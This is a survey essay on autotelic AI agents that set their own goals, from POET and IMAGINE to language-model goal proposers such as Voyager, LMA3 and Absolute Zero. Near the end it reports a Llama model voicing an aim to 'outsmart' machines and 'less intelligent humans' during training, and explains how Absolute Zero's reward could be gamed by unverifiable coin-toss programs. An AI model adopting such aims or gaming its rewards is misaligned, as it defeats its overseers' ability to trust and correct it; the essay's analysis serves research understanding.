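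Colas and colleagues count methods like DIAYN as fully autotelic because the agent learns its own test of success, a classifier. However, the agent does not choose which skill to attempt. Each skill is drawn at random from a fixed list, with equal probability. Eysenbach and colleagues kept the probabilities equal on purpose, and their agent developed more varied skills than one trained with an earlier method, which learned how often to draw each skill. That method soon drew only a handful, because the skills that were already distinct got most of the practice.

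### Problems that arrive with their solvers

In 2011 Schmidhuber proposed POWERPLAY, a system that searches for a new task and a way to solve it at the same time. It starts with a solver that can already do some tasks. It then tries pairs of a new task and a change to the solver, roughly starting with those that take the least computation to find and check. It accepts a pair if the old solver fails the new task, the changed solver succeeds, and the changed solver can still do everything on the list of earlier tasks. The new task then joins the list. A new task can also be to do an old one faster or with less memory.

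In the room, an agent that could stack two blocks and pull the lever might next add the task "stack two blocks, then pull the lever", well before a tower of five, because the combined task would require a smaller change. Each step stays manageable, but the simplest unsolved problem may also be dull. Checking all the old tasks takes longer as the list grows, unless the system can work out which tasks a change leaves unaffected.

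Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, keep many problems and solvers going at once. Each problem is a stretch of simulated ground with stumps, gaps, steps or rough patches, and each solver is a neural network that controls a two-legged walker. The system starts from flat ground and repeats a cycle:

1. It takes courses on which a walker scores at least 200 and makes random changes to copies of them, such as widening the gaps.
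2. It tries existing walkers on each new course and discards the course if the score is below 50, which counts as too hard, or above 300, which counts as too easy.
3. It ranks the remaining courses by how much they differ from earlier ones and adds the most unusual, keeping up to 20 active at a time.
4. It trains each walker on its own course, and sometimes replaces it with a walker from another course that does better there.

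The exchanges in the last step matter because a walker can get stuck with a poor gait. In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along on one knee. Its descendants on a course with stumps had to stand up, and when one of them moved back to the flat ground, it did better than the walker that shuffled.

Wang and colleagues then tried other ways of training walkers for courses that POET had invented and solved, counting a score of 230 as success. Walkers trained from scratch tended to stop and stay in front of an obstacle, because falling lowered their score. Training on a series of courses that led directly from flat ground to the target worked for some easier targets but for none in the hardest class. Training on problems outside that direct series therefore helped, at least for this walker and these obstacles.

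The original POET describes a course by a few quantities, such as the height of the stumps and the width of the gaps, so it eventually runs out of different courses. In the 2020 extension, *Enhanced POET*, a small neural network draws the ground, which allows a much greater variety of shapes. The extension also changes the test of whether a course is new. Two courses count as different if the existing walkers rank differently on them, so a strange-looking hill doesn't count as new if the same walkers do well on it as on an old one. The number of new courses created and solved levelled off with the original POET but was still rising with the extension when the experiment ended. In later systems, language models write the environments.

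### Writing goals as programs

If a goal is a program, running it on a record of what the agent did gives a score, so the program both represents the goal and tests for success. Programs can also describe goals that depend on a sequence of events, whereas in the systems that Colas and colleagues survey, an agent can check its goal from a single state.

In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys. One game involved throwing a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. The researchers collected 98 games and translated them by hand into a small programming language. They then made about 100,000 damaged copies by replacing random parts of the programs, and trained a scoring function to tell the originals from the copies. The function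 uses 89 features, such as program length and whether people had ever managed the actions the program calls for.

The game generator starts with random programs and no human games. It sorts the programs into 2,000 cells according to features such as how many kinds of throwing or stacking they involve. It then changes one at random and puts the result in its matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring program. Of the 2,000 final programs, 1,889 scored higher than the lowest-scoring human game. The human games occupied only 47 cells, so nearly all the generated games were of kinds no participant had proposed.

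A hundred other people then rated a sample of games without knowing where they came from. Davidson and colleagues report that generated games from the same cells as human ones got similar ratings to the human games on all seven questions, including fun and creativity. Raters found generated games from other cells less human-like, harder to understand and less fun to play than the human games. Some combined sensible parts that did not belong together, such as throwing golf balls and placing blocks. The researchers had left out the ten lowest-scoring games of this kind, so the comparison probably makes such games look better than they are.

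People tended to find games with higher scores more fun and more human-like but less creative, as one would expect from a scoring function that learned to recognize typical games. The study shows that a program can produce plausible goals, but no agent in the study chose or pursued them.

### Does sampling rule out invention?

One could object that none of these systems invents anything, because whoever wrote each generator fixed the space of possible outputs it draws from, and any supposedly new goal was already in that space.

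With five blocks, "put X on Y" gives 5 × 4 = 20 goals. Chains of three such steps give 20³ = 8,000, including pointless ones such as putting A on B three times. An agent that tried one chain a minute would finish in less than six days, and the designer could print the whole list. The objection seems right for chains this short, but there are about 10 trillion chains of ten steps, and trying one a second would take more than 300,000 years. The designer's rule covers all of them, though the designer has thought of a few at most.

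These goals can be new in three senses. A goal can be one the agent has never attempted, as most of the 8,000 chains are for the first few days. It can also be one the agent could not previously represent. Suppose a RIG robot has only ever seen a closed door and its imagined scenes never include an open one. If it knocks the door open by accident and retrains its network on the new images, it can then take an open door as a goal, though open doors are new only to the robot. A goal can also be new to the designers, as many of the generated bedroom games probably were to the researchers. A ten-step chain can surprise the designers in this way even though the agent could represent it from the start.

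In *The Creative Mind* (1990), a book about human creativity, the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. She also distinguished exploring a space of ideas from transforming it, which lets a person think things she could not think before. The robot that learns to represent open doors modestly transforms its space of goals.

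The objector can reply that the network's design already determined which pictures it could learn to draw, so the robot has only moved around in a larger space. This is true, but it is equally true of people, whose brains also limit what they can think. If a goal is new only when its author could never have come up with it, then nobody has ever had a new goal, and the objection does not single out machines.

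Who decides which goals come up is still a reasonable question. An agent with 20 possible goals will soon have tried them all, so the boundary of the space matters most. If there are 10 trillion, the agent will try only a tiny fraction, so the rule for selecting goals matters more.

### New to whom?

Sigaud and colleagues (2023) define a process as open-ended for an observer if, at any moment, it will later produce something that the observer considers new. A list of 8,000 chains fails this test for an observer who remembers them all, but it might pass if the observer keeps forgetting them.

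Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, add a second requirement. A system is open-ended for an observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting what the system produces at time $T$, after watching it up to time $t$. The system's products are novel if, for any $t$ and any later $T$, there is an even later $T'$ that is harder to predict:

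$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

They are learnable if watching for longer, up to some $t'$ between $t$ and $T$, makes the same product easier to predict:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Suppose someone watches the agent in the room for ten days and then predicts which goals it will pursue. Her error is 0.4 for day 20 and 0.6 for day 30, so the later goals are harder to predict. If she watches until day 20, her error for day 30 falls to 0.3, so watching longer improves her predictions. Video static has neither property. Once she knows its average brightness, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones, and watching more of them does not help.

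Both definitions make newness relative to an observer. Under the first definition, an observer who compares single pixels will find every frame of static new, while one who just sees static will not. A child might find each new tower surprising, while an engineer sees the same stacking rule every time. The same agent can therefore be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Calling an agent open-ended does not establish whether it has any standard of its own for preferring one goal to another.

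### Filters

Designers of these systems decide much of what counts as a worthwhile goal through the filters they add. POET discards courses that are too easy or too hard, and POWERPLAY never reaches tasks that would take too long to solve. Colas and colleagues describe other systems that train one network to propose goals to another and reward it for goals that are neither too easy nor impossible. These filters save practice time, but they also reflect the designers' view that goals should help the agent learn.

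People often have other reasons for setting goals. Davidson and colleagues mention Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space in a supermarket car park. He could presumably park already, so a filter that evaluated each attempt separately would reject his goal as too easy.

In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) proposes that an agent might come up with its own objectives by following a higher-order objective that depends on features of the agent rather than on an external task. His example is expected prediction error. Such an agent could invent goals that nobody had listed, but it would rank them by a standard that Gershman chose. In all the systems that invent goals, the designer still supplies the medium in which the agent can express them, the method of searching it, and the drive or filter that determines which goals are kept.

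## Taking goals from other people, from 2020

A RIG robot that has only ever seen a closed door cannot set itself the goal of opening it, but a person could tell it that doors open. In *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (2022), Colas, Karch and colleagues argue that most autotelic agents were limited because they learned alone. These agents' goals were concrete, usually to make what they sensed match a target, and often resembled what they had already experienced. Other people's words and customs help people set themselves abstract goals, such as becoming a good chess player.

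### Piaget's child and Vygotsky's

The solitary agent follows the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's account of childhood, in which children set their own goals and learn by acting on the physical world. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky emphasised the role of other people. In his view, the higher mental abilities appear first between people and then inside the child, a shift he called internalisation.

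Suppose a girl can stack two blocks on her own, but can stack four if her father tells her to put the big ones at the bottom. The tasks she can do only with help make up what Vygotsky called her zone of proximal development. The zone moves as she learns, so her father has to keep changing the help he gives.

When she next plays alone, she may tell herself aloud, "Big one first." Piaget had noticed that children talk to themselves about what they are doing. Vygotsky observed that they also use this private speech to plan, and use it more when a task is harder. Over time it gets shorter and quieter until it becomes silent inner speech, in which the girl can give herself the advice her father used to give.

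### Three parts of a Vygotskian agent

Colas and colleagues propose building agents that develop in a similar way. Their design has three parts. The first is social exchange, in which people, or programs standing in for them, talk to the agent about what it is doing. They may describe or explain its actions, or suggest a plan.

The agent then has to find structure in the language it hears. If people repeatedly ask it to grasp red things, its network learns to respond to colour, although nobody programmed a category of red. Agents trained this way can often combine what they have learned. For example, an agent that has practised grasping blue objects and putting green objects on a table may be able to grasp a green object the first time someone asks.

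An agent that can only extract structure still needs somebody to talk to it. In the third part, which corresponds to inner speech, the agent therefore learns to produce the kinds of sentences it used to hear, such as descriptions of its behaviour, plans, explanations and new goals. Few systems did this in 2022, and most of those produced only one kind of sentence.

### IMAGINE

An agent from two years earlier, IMAGINE, already had all three parts in a simple form. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) described it in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* and placed it in Playground, a flat simulated world. Each scene contains three objects from 32 types, including animals, plants, furniture, food and water. The agent can move around and grasp things. It can make an animal grow by bringing it food or water, but a plant grows only with water. Its goals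 are short sentences about going somewhere, grasping something or growing something, such as "grasp red cat", and it can achieve 256 of them.

The agent's partner is a program that plays the part of a parent. At the start of each round, the agent picks a goal and the partner puts the objects it needs into the scene, along with some distractions. When the round ends, the partner describes what the agent has done, whether or not the agent was trying to do it. For example, if the agent has picked up a red door, the partner produces the sentence "you grasp red door". The agent removes the "you" and adds the rest to its list of goals. The partner never gives instructions or rewards.

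The agent learns its success test from these descriptions. Each one is an example of a goal achieved in a particular scene, and every known goal that the partner left out counts as not achieved there. A neural network learns to give each object $i$ a score $r_i$ between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the sentence. The goal counts as achieved if any object scores above one half:

$$R_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_i > 0.5 \text{ for some object } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

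Once the network has learned this, the agent can judge its own attempts without the partner.

To invent goals, the agent looks for sentences it has learned that differ by one word. Given "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. If it has also learned "grasp green tree", it can produce "grow green tree", which the partner has never said. Once this mechanism is switched on, the agent picks an imagined goal half the time. Language helps because swapping a word is far easier than composing a picture of something the agent has never seen.

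The researchers kept 64 of the 256 achievable goals out of the partner's descriptions, including all those about growing plants. The program imagined 136 new goals from the other 192. Of these, 56 were achievable (41 per cent, although the paper reports 45). The rest were ungrammatical, like "grasp red blue thing", or impossible, like "grow red lamp". The program missed eight of the withheld goals because they contained "flower", a word the partner never used.

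Agents that imagined goals succeeded at the withheld goals 76 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent for otherwise identical agents that did not. With ten agents in each group, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.0001). The agents' behaviour with plants shows where much of the gain came from. Before imagining any goals, the agents treated plants like animals and brought them food as often as water. Nobody had told them that plants could grow, but once they began trying to grow them, their success test rewarded them only when a plant grew, and they learned to bring water more often.

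Random strings of words, used in place of the imagined goals, produced no significant improvement. The original method also produced no significant improvement when the researchers doubled the number of useless sentences. However, agents that imagined goals and had a partner for only the first tenth of the rounds still did better than agents that had a partner throughout but imagined no goals.

These results depend on the network the designers gave the agent, which treats a scene as a set of separate objects with the same kinds of features. When the policy network instead took in the whole scene at once, success on the withheld goals was about 15 per cent with imagination and 17 per cent without. The learned success test was also unreliable on goals the partner had never described. In a separate check, it scored 0.98 out of 1 on described goals and 0.64 on the others, so an agent pursuing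 an imagined goal may sometimes reward itself for the wrong thing.

### Learning to act before learning to talk

IMAGINE needs language to represent any goal, whereas infants pursue goals before they can speak. In *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation*, Akakzia, Colas and colleagues (2020) separated goals from language. Their agent, DECSTR, controls a simulated robot arm that moves three blocks. It represents the scene by nine yes-or-no facts about which blocks are close together and which are above others. These facts allow 512 combinations, but only 35 are physically possible.

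DECSTR first discovers these arrangements and practises reaching them. Like CURIOUS, it favours goals on which its success rate is changing, but it also gives more weight to goals it still fails to reach. It groups goals by when it discovered them, since it tends to find the easy ones first, so it doesn't need an expert to group them. The partner helps by sometimes starting a round with blocks already stacked or with a block in the gripper. Akakzia and colleagues report that the agent learns to reach all 35 arrangements.

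Language comes in only after this. The partner uses simple sentences, such as "get red above green", to describe changes, and a network learns to generate arrangements that fit a sentence. Several arrangements usually fit, so the agent can try another if its first attempt fails.

Five blocks can be arranged in about 70,000 ways, some of which are hard for an agent to find alone. In *Help Me Explore*, Akakzia, Serris and colleagues (2022) gave a later agent, GANGSTR, a simulated tutor with a map of all the arrangements. The tutor proposes an arrangement at the edge of what the agent has discovered. If the agent reaches it, the tutor proposes an unfamiliar one that is a single block move away. If the agent fails to reach the second arrangement, it stores the pair and can practise going from the first to the second later without the tutor. With a few interventions, GANGSTR learned to build towers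 of five blocks, which it had not managed on its own. Sigaud and colleagues report that tutoring the agent in a moderate share of rounds worked better than tutoring it in none or all of them.

The researchers call this later practice internalisation, but it is much less than Vygotsky had in mind. The girl with the blocks learns her father's way of guiding her, and could use it on a task he never mentioned. GANGSTR takes a pair of goals from its tutor but doesn't learn the tutor's method of choosing such pairs.

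### Agreeing on a goal

Other learners can influence an agent's goals too. In *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*, Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues (2022) put two agents in a simulated room with six landmarks. Each agent could choose the goal of having one particular landmark visited, or two visited at once, which takes both agents. That gives six individual goals and 15 cooperative ones. If both agents choose at random, they pick the same cooperative goal in only about 3 per cent of rounds. In many other rounds their goals conflict, so an agent can fail however well it acts.

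To let the agents coordinate, the researchers had one of them, chosen at random each round, pick a goal and send one of 30 signals to the other. The signals meant nothing at first. Each agent kept a table of how much reward had followed each pairing of signal and goal, and used it to decide which signal to send and which goal to choose when it received one. At the end of training, the researchers gave both agents the same goals and measured their average reward. Agents that had chosen goals independently scored 0.83, and those that had signalled scored 0.91. Agents that had always received a shared goal from outside scored 0.92, so signalling recovered nearly all of the difference.

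The agent receiving the signal did not always adopt the sender's goal. In one run, cooperative goals gave four times the reward of individual ones, and the receiver learned that a certain signal meant the sender was heading for a particular landmark. The receiver then chose the cooperative goal that combined this landmark with another, and got the larger reward while the sender pursued only its own goal.

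### Can a goal learned from others be one's own?

Every word in IMAGINE's goals comes from its partner. Deci and Ryan accept that people can learn a value from others and still make it their own. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000) develops a similar idea, starting from the fact that people become who they are through their relationships with others. On many of the views in the collection, people can govern themselves only because others have helped them learn to reflect, imagine alternatives and trust their own judgement. A girl whose aunt teaches her to argue about politics may later use those skills to reject her aunt's politics.

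IMAGINE shows a small part of this. Its agent gets the words "grow" and "tree" from a partner who never puts them together, and combines them into a goal the partner did not suggest. The partner's influence therefore also helps the agent go beyond what it has heard.

Upbringing can also leave a person unable to refuse what she has learned. In her own essay in the collection, Stoljar discusses the sociologist Kristin Luker's interviews with women who had taken risks with contraception. The women had weighed the costs and benefits, but Stoljar argues that some of them were relying on oppressive norms they had absorbed, such as the idea that a respectable woman does not plan for sex. On Deci and Ryan's scale, a woman who fully endorses such a norm could count as autonomous. Stoljar concludes that reflection and endorsement are not enough for autonomy. Other philosophers reply that judging autonomy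 by the content of people's values may unfairly deny it to someone who has examined a traditional way of life and chosen to keep it.

The dispute is about which values a self-governing person can hold. Both sides can accept that she must be able to consider and reject what others have taught her, and this requirement gives a clearer test for machines.

### Whether the agents can refuse

IMAGINE adds every description it receives to its list of goals and has no step for rejecting one. It may go many rounds without choosing a particular goal, but only because it samples at random. It keeps even imagined goals that always fail, such as "grow red lamp". Colas and colleagues suggest training several success tests and filtering out goals for which the tests give different results. That would remove meaningless goals, but would not show whether a meaningful one was worth pursuing.

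DECSTR has some choice about how to carry out an instruction, but not about whether to. GANGSTR immediately pursues any goal its tutor suggests. Sigaud and colleagues regard this as a shortcoming and propose a mechanism for weighing a tutor's goals against the agent's own. Different settings would make agents more or less teachable, a variation the researchers compare to personality.

Such a mechanism would let an agent ignore its tutor, but an agent set to ignore three in ten suggestions at random would not be refusing any of them for a reason. The agents that exchange signals come closer to refusing for a reason, since one can disregard the other's goal when a different goal brings more reward. But the designers fixed the reward for each goal, and the agent cannot question it.

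Real tutors cannot assume that a child will cooperate. Sigaud and colleagues describe a study of 30 children learning to build with blocks, in which the tutor first had to draw them away from their own goals and then keep them from giving up. They also cite evidence that children who play freely with a toy before anyone teaches them can form their own interest in it, which gives them an alternative to the tutor's suggestion.

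Colas and colleagues accept in their 2022 paper that learning from a culture can reinforce its mistakes. They want agents to learn to think critically, as children do at school, and to test and revise what they are told. An agent in Playground could learn by experiment that lamps do not grow, but it could not learn that way whether growing plants is a good use of its time. It would need another reason to reject that goal.

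### The programme in 2025 and 2026

Writing a social partner by hand is practical only in small worlds. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) proposed moving autotelic agents into text-based games, where goals and observations are both made of words, and drawing common sense from pretrained language models. MAGELLAN (2025) works in such a text world but has no social partner.

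*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) applies Vygotsky's ideas to machines that imitate people. A model that handles both images and text describes recorded behaviour, and a second network learns to generate compressed versions of these descriptions, which guide the machine's actions. This resembles Vygotsky's account of outer speech becoming inner speech, but the machine learns its behaviour from demonstrations, not from goals it sets itself.

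*Position* (2026) is closer to the original proposal. It argues that language models already give agents broad knowledge of the world, and that agents should now learn by negotiating with others and criticising one another's interpretations. Their internal dialogue would then develop from this public debate. This might produce an agent that could argue with a suggestion, but the paper does not demonstrate an agent refusing one.

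*LLMs and the ZPD* (2026) questions whether language models can already think in the way such proposals need. It argues that they use language to perform, without using its power to represent things, and that somebody must still teach them to think with symbols. If so, a model that can say "no" fluently may still be unable to consider what it is refusing. In the agents that learn goals from a partner, the designer still supplies the partner, the terms in which the agent can represent a goal, and the rule for using what the partner tells it.

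## Language models as goal proposers, from 2023

The simulated partner in IMAGINE could describe only what it had been programmed to describe. A person would know many more goals, but agents of this kind need thousands of rounds of practice, and few people would sit through them all. In 2023, researchers began replacing the partner with pretrained language models. These models learn to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing, and in doing so pick up a good deal about what people do with things. Given a description of the room with the lever, the blocks and the screen, and asked what to try, a language model will probably suggest pulling the lever or building a tower. It is unlikely to suggest arranging the blocks by their distance from the screen, although that would be just as new to the agent.

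### Suggesting goals from a description of the scene

Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) argue in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* that novelty alone is a poor guide for an agent that has no task yet. For example, the furniture in a house can be arranged in countless new ways, but very few are useful. Their method, ELLM, instead prompts a language model to suggest goals.

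At each step, a captioning program describes in words what the agent can see. The language model receives this description, a list of verbs and the question "What do you do?", and it answers with a few goals, such as chopping down a tree. The program drops any goal that the agent has already achieved in the same round. Once the agent has acted, a captioning program describes what it did, and a second language model converts the caption $c$ and each goal $g_i$ into lists of numbers. The agent's reward depends on the similarity $\Delta$ between them:

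$$r = \begin{cases} \max_i \Delta(c, g_i) & \text{if this is above a threshold } T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Du and colleagues tested ELLM in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the building game Minecraft. They added actions so that the agent could also attempt senseless things, such as eating a zombie. ELLM agents learned to unlock about six of the game's achievements per round. Agents that sought only novelty unlocked fewer than three, and agents rewarded for exactly the right goals unlocked nine.

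About 65 per cent of the suggested goals were sensible and achievable, 16 per cent made little sense, 14 per cent did not fit the scene, and 5 per cent were impossible in Crafter, such as building a house. The impossible goals did little harm because the agent never received a reward for them. Goals that made little sense were a bigger problem because they made up 32 per cent of rewarded goals.

The model also never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which a Crafter player needs to mine stone. A bad suggestion wastes some of an agent's time, but an omission like this may mean the agent never learns the skill.

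One version of the ELLM agent could read the suggested goals, and another received the same rewards without seeing them. The two explored about equally well. The second agent had a goal generator but represented no goals, so it was not autotelic in the sense Colas and colleagues prefer. Seeing the goals did help later, when the researchers gave the agents specific tasks.

Du and colleagues also tried ELLM on a simulated robot that tidies rooms, asking the language model whether each object belonged in each place. The model ruled out wrong places well, such as the kitchen sink for a vase, but in one of the four rooms it identified only half of the right ones. Some of its mistakes were matters of taste, such as putting a vase on the living-room table, where the people who supplied the correct answers had not.

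### A curriculum in Minecraft

ELLM gave its language model information about the current scene but no record of what the agent had learned. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) added that record. Its agent plays Minecraft, where players gather materials and make tools, with no fixed final goal. The researchers prompt GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to "discover as many diverse things as possible" while avoiding tasks that are still too hard. The prompt also lists the agent's belongings, health and surroundings, and the tasks it has completed and failed. GPT-4 replies with the next task. In a desert, it might propose collecting sand and cactus before looking for iron.

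GPT-4 then writes a short program to carry out the task. If the program fails, GPT-4 receives the error messages and tries again. One program called for an acacia axe, which does not exist in Minecraft, and after the error GPT-4 rewrote the program to make a wooden axe. A separate copy of GPT-4 checks the agent's state to decide whether the task is complete. After four unsuccessful attempts, the agent moves on to another task. Successful programs go into a library, and GPT-4 can reuse them in later programs, so the agent gains skills even though nobody retrains GPT-4.

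In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager collected 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the agents Wang and colleagues compared it with. It made its first wooden tool after an average of six rounds, compared with 92 for AutoGPT, a program that splits a broad goal into smaller ones. Voyager was also the only agent to make a diamond tool, but it did so in only one of three runs. The researchers had adapted the other methods from text-based tasks, so Voyager was not compared with agents designed for this task.

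The library was useful outside the world where the agent built it. In a new world, the agent completed four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass, in all three attempts at each. AutoGPT completed none on its own, but with Voyager's library it completed three of the four at least once.

GPT-4 had also learned from the internet how people play Minecraft, so much of what looks like a well-judged series of goals is probably the order in which human players do things.

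### Describing, proposing and judging

Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, used a language model for everything IMAGINE's partner had done and more. They call the model a crude stand-in for human interests and common sense. Their agent, LMA3, acts in a text-only kitchen with seven ingredients and a few tools, and can take 25 actions per round. ChatGPT does three jobs:

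1. After each round, it reads a transcript and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, whether or not the agent was pursuing them.
2. It checks these goals, and the ones the agent was pursuing, against the transcript.
3. Before a new round, it proposes a goal and breaks it down into two to four goals that the agent has already mastered.

The third job starts only after 4,000 rounds. Until then, the agent picks at random from the goals it has discovered.

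The kitchen is the same at the start of every round, so the agent can learn by storing the shortest series of actions that achieved each goal. The researchers kept the learning method simple because they were interested in where goals come from. An agent in a changing kitchen would need a better method.

LMA3 collected about 9,000 differently worded goals in 10,000 rounds. Some were plain, such as slicing a yellow potato, and others used ideas that the game's vocabulary lacks, such as wasting food. Many probably overlap, since "grab" and "pick up" can mean the same thing. To check that the agent had learned things people care about, Colas and colleagues wrote 69 goals and hid them from the agent. When they searched its stored actions at the end, they found ways to achieve 98 per cent of these goals.

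The more elaborate goals were much less varied. Every goal ChatGPT proposed by combining earlier ones was some kind of recipe, which the researchers attributed to the world containing only a kitchen.

ChatGPT also made mistakes as a judge. On 100 transcripts that people had labelled, it passed 9 per cent of the failures and failed 9 per cent of the successes. There were only 44 failures, so the first figure rests on about four mistakes. Even a small error rate matters when a goal is hard. If the agent achieved a goal in 50 of 1,000 attempts, a judge with these error rates would pass about 46 of the successes and 86 of the 950 failures, so nearly two-thirds of the attempts it passed would be failures. Because LMA3 keeps the shortest series of actions for each goal, a short one that passed by mistake could replace a longer one that worked.

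### Asking what is interesting

An agent with thousands of possible goals can spend all its time on trivial variations. It might learn to build a tower with the red block on top, then the blue one, then the green one. Each tower is new and may take a little practice, so an agent that chooses goals by novelty or learning progress could still pick them.

In OMNI (2023), Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune used a language model to rule out such goals. The model receives a list of what the agent already does well and predicts which other tasks people would find interesting. Of these, the agent practises the tasks on which its success rate is changing. In Crafter and other simulated worlds, agents that chose tasks this way learned more than agents that used learning progress alone.

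Maxence Faldor, Zhang and colleagues extended the method in OMNI-EPIC (2024), which can add tasks nobody has listed. One language model describes a new task after seeing similar ones that agents have solved or failed. Another writes a program that creates the environment and tests for success. A language model then compares the task with its nearest neighbours and discards it if it is not interestingly different. Otherwise, an agent trains on it, and the result goes into the archive that shapes later proposals. The cycle is similar to POET's, but uses a language model to create tasks instead of random changes to the terrain. When the researchers removed either the archive or the check for interesting differences, the system produced less variety.

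### Problems that a model sets for itself

In Voyager and LMA3, the language model proposes goals but does not itself learn from the attempts. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model both to set problems and to solve them. Developers often train language models to reason by rewarding correct answers, which normally requires a large collection of problems and answers written or selected by people. Zhao and colleagues wanted to train a model without such a collection.

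Every problem involves a short computer program, an input and the resulting output. For example, a program that doubles a number and adds one returns 7 when the input is 3. Depending on the kind of problem, the model must predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that makes the program return a given output, or write a program that fits a hint and some pairs of inputs and outputs, such as 3 and 7 or 5 and 11. In the third kind, the program must also work for pairs the model was not given.

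For the first two kinds, a round of training works like this:

1. The model sees a few of its earlier problems and writes a new program with an input.
2. A code executor, which is ordinary software for running programs, runs the proposal. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs when run twice.
3. The model tries several times to solve the problem, and the executor checks its answers.
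4. The model receives one reward for the problem it set and another for its answers, and training adjusts the same network on both.

The process starts from a single program that returns its input. Every valid problem stays in memory, even if the model received no reward for setting it.

A correct answer earns 1. If $\bar{r}$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for setting the problem is

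$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at each problem:

| Attempts that succeed | Solve rate | Reward for setting the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

The formula gives the highest reward to problems that the model almost always fails, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as rewarding moderate difficulty. It also measures only how hard a problem is now, not whether the model is getting better at it.

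A problem that depends on luck, like the goal of seeing a dark screen, can therefore go on earning a reward. If a program tossed a coin, the model could guess the result half the time and would earn 0.5 for setting the problem. Zhao and colleagues exclude random programs because an answer is hard to check when the output varies from run to run. They prompt the model to avoid such programs, and the executor runs each program twice, which catches some that get through, but two coin tosses match half the time. A program that scrambles its input beyond recognition and returns 0 or 1 would pass every check. The model could still guess the answer half the time, so it would earn the same reward as for a good challenge.

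The researchers tested the trained models on standard coding and mathematics problems excluded from training. The main model started from a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 designed for coding. Its average score rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems collected by people. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points to 39.1, although it had trained only on programs. Several models trained on mathematics problems still scored higher in mathematics, at up to 45.8.

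Larger models gained more. A model with 3 billion parameters improved by 5.7 points, and one with 14 billion improved by 13.2. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, improved by only 3.2 points, less than it gained from problems that people had collected, so the method seems to build on abilities a model already has. "Zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training, since all these models had first learned from human text and code.

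Zhao and colleagues tested how much the reward for setting problems contributed. When they trained the model only to solve problems and relied on the prompt for new ones, the average score fell by just 1.4 points, from 46.8 to 45.4. When they stopped showing the model its earlier problems, the score fell by 3 points. In this experiment, which used one model of moderate size, the wording and examples in the prompt seem to have accounted for much of the model's success in finding useful problems.

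Other attempts to make the problems harder or more varied helped little. When the researchers required new programs to include old ones, the model often wrote one that just returned the old program's result. Extra rewards for complexity and variety made no clear difference. Removing comments from the programs worsened performance, possibly because the model had been leaving hints in them that made some problems solvable.

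During training, the Llama model once wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need oversight. The statement is weak evidence of a hostile goal, because the prompt had asked for a difficult puzzle to use as an intelligence test, but it does show that a model can embellish the purpose it is given without being asked.

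R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues released later in 2025, uses one copy of a model to propose problems and another to solve them. It rewards the proposer most for problems that the solver gets right half the time. R-Zero has no code executor to check answers, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct, even when the solver consistently makes the same error. The researchers found that these answers became less reliable as the problems got harder. Absolute Zero avoids this weakness by running code to check answers, but this limits it to problems that code can check.

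### The prompt as a drive

The drive, or standing preference among goals, is a formula in CURIOUS, but in these systems much of it is a sentence or two of English. Voyager's instruction to discover diverse things ranks goals by novelty, much as Skew-Fit's weights do.

| System | What the designers ask for | What decides success | What the system keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLM | An answer to "What do you do?", in the style of two examples | Similarity between the goal and a caption | A policy |
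| Voyager | Diverse discoveries that are not too hard | A second copy of GPT-4 | Programs that worked |
| LMA3 | A "new, interesting, or creative goal" | ChatGPT, reading a transcript | The shortest actions for each goal |
| Absolute Zero | A new and creative program that takes deep reasoning to work out | A code executor | All valid problems, and the trained model |

The designers' instructions are often more specific than a summary suggests. *VoyagerVision* (2025), which builds on Voyager, notes that the prompt for choosing tasks focuses on collecting resources "from wooden to diamond". Wang and colleagues measured Voyager's success by the same progression, so the agent's climb from wood to diamond partly reflected its instructions. Zhao and colleagues specify difficulty in the reward and also in their instructions, which suggest techniques for making a program difficult, such as trees,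 graphs and recursion.

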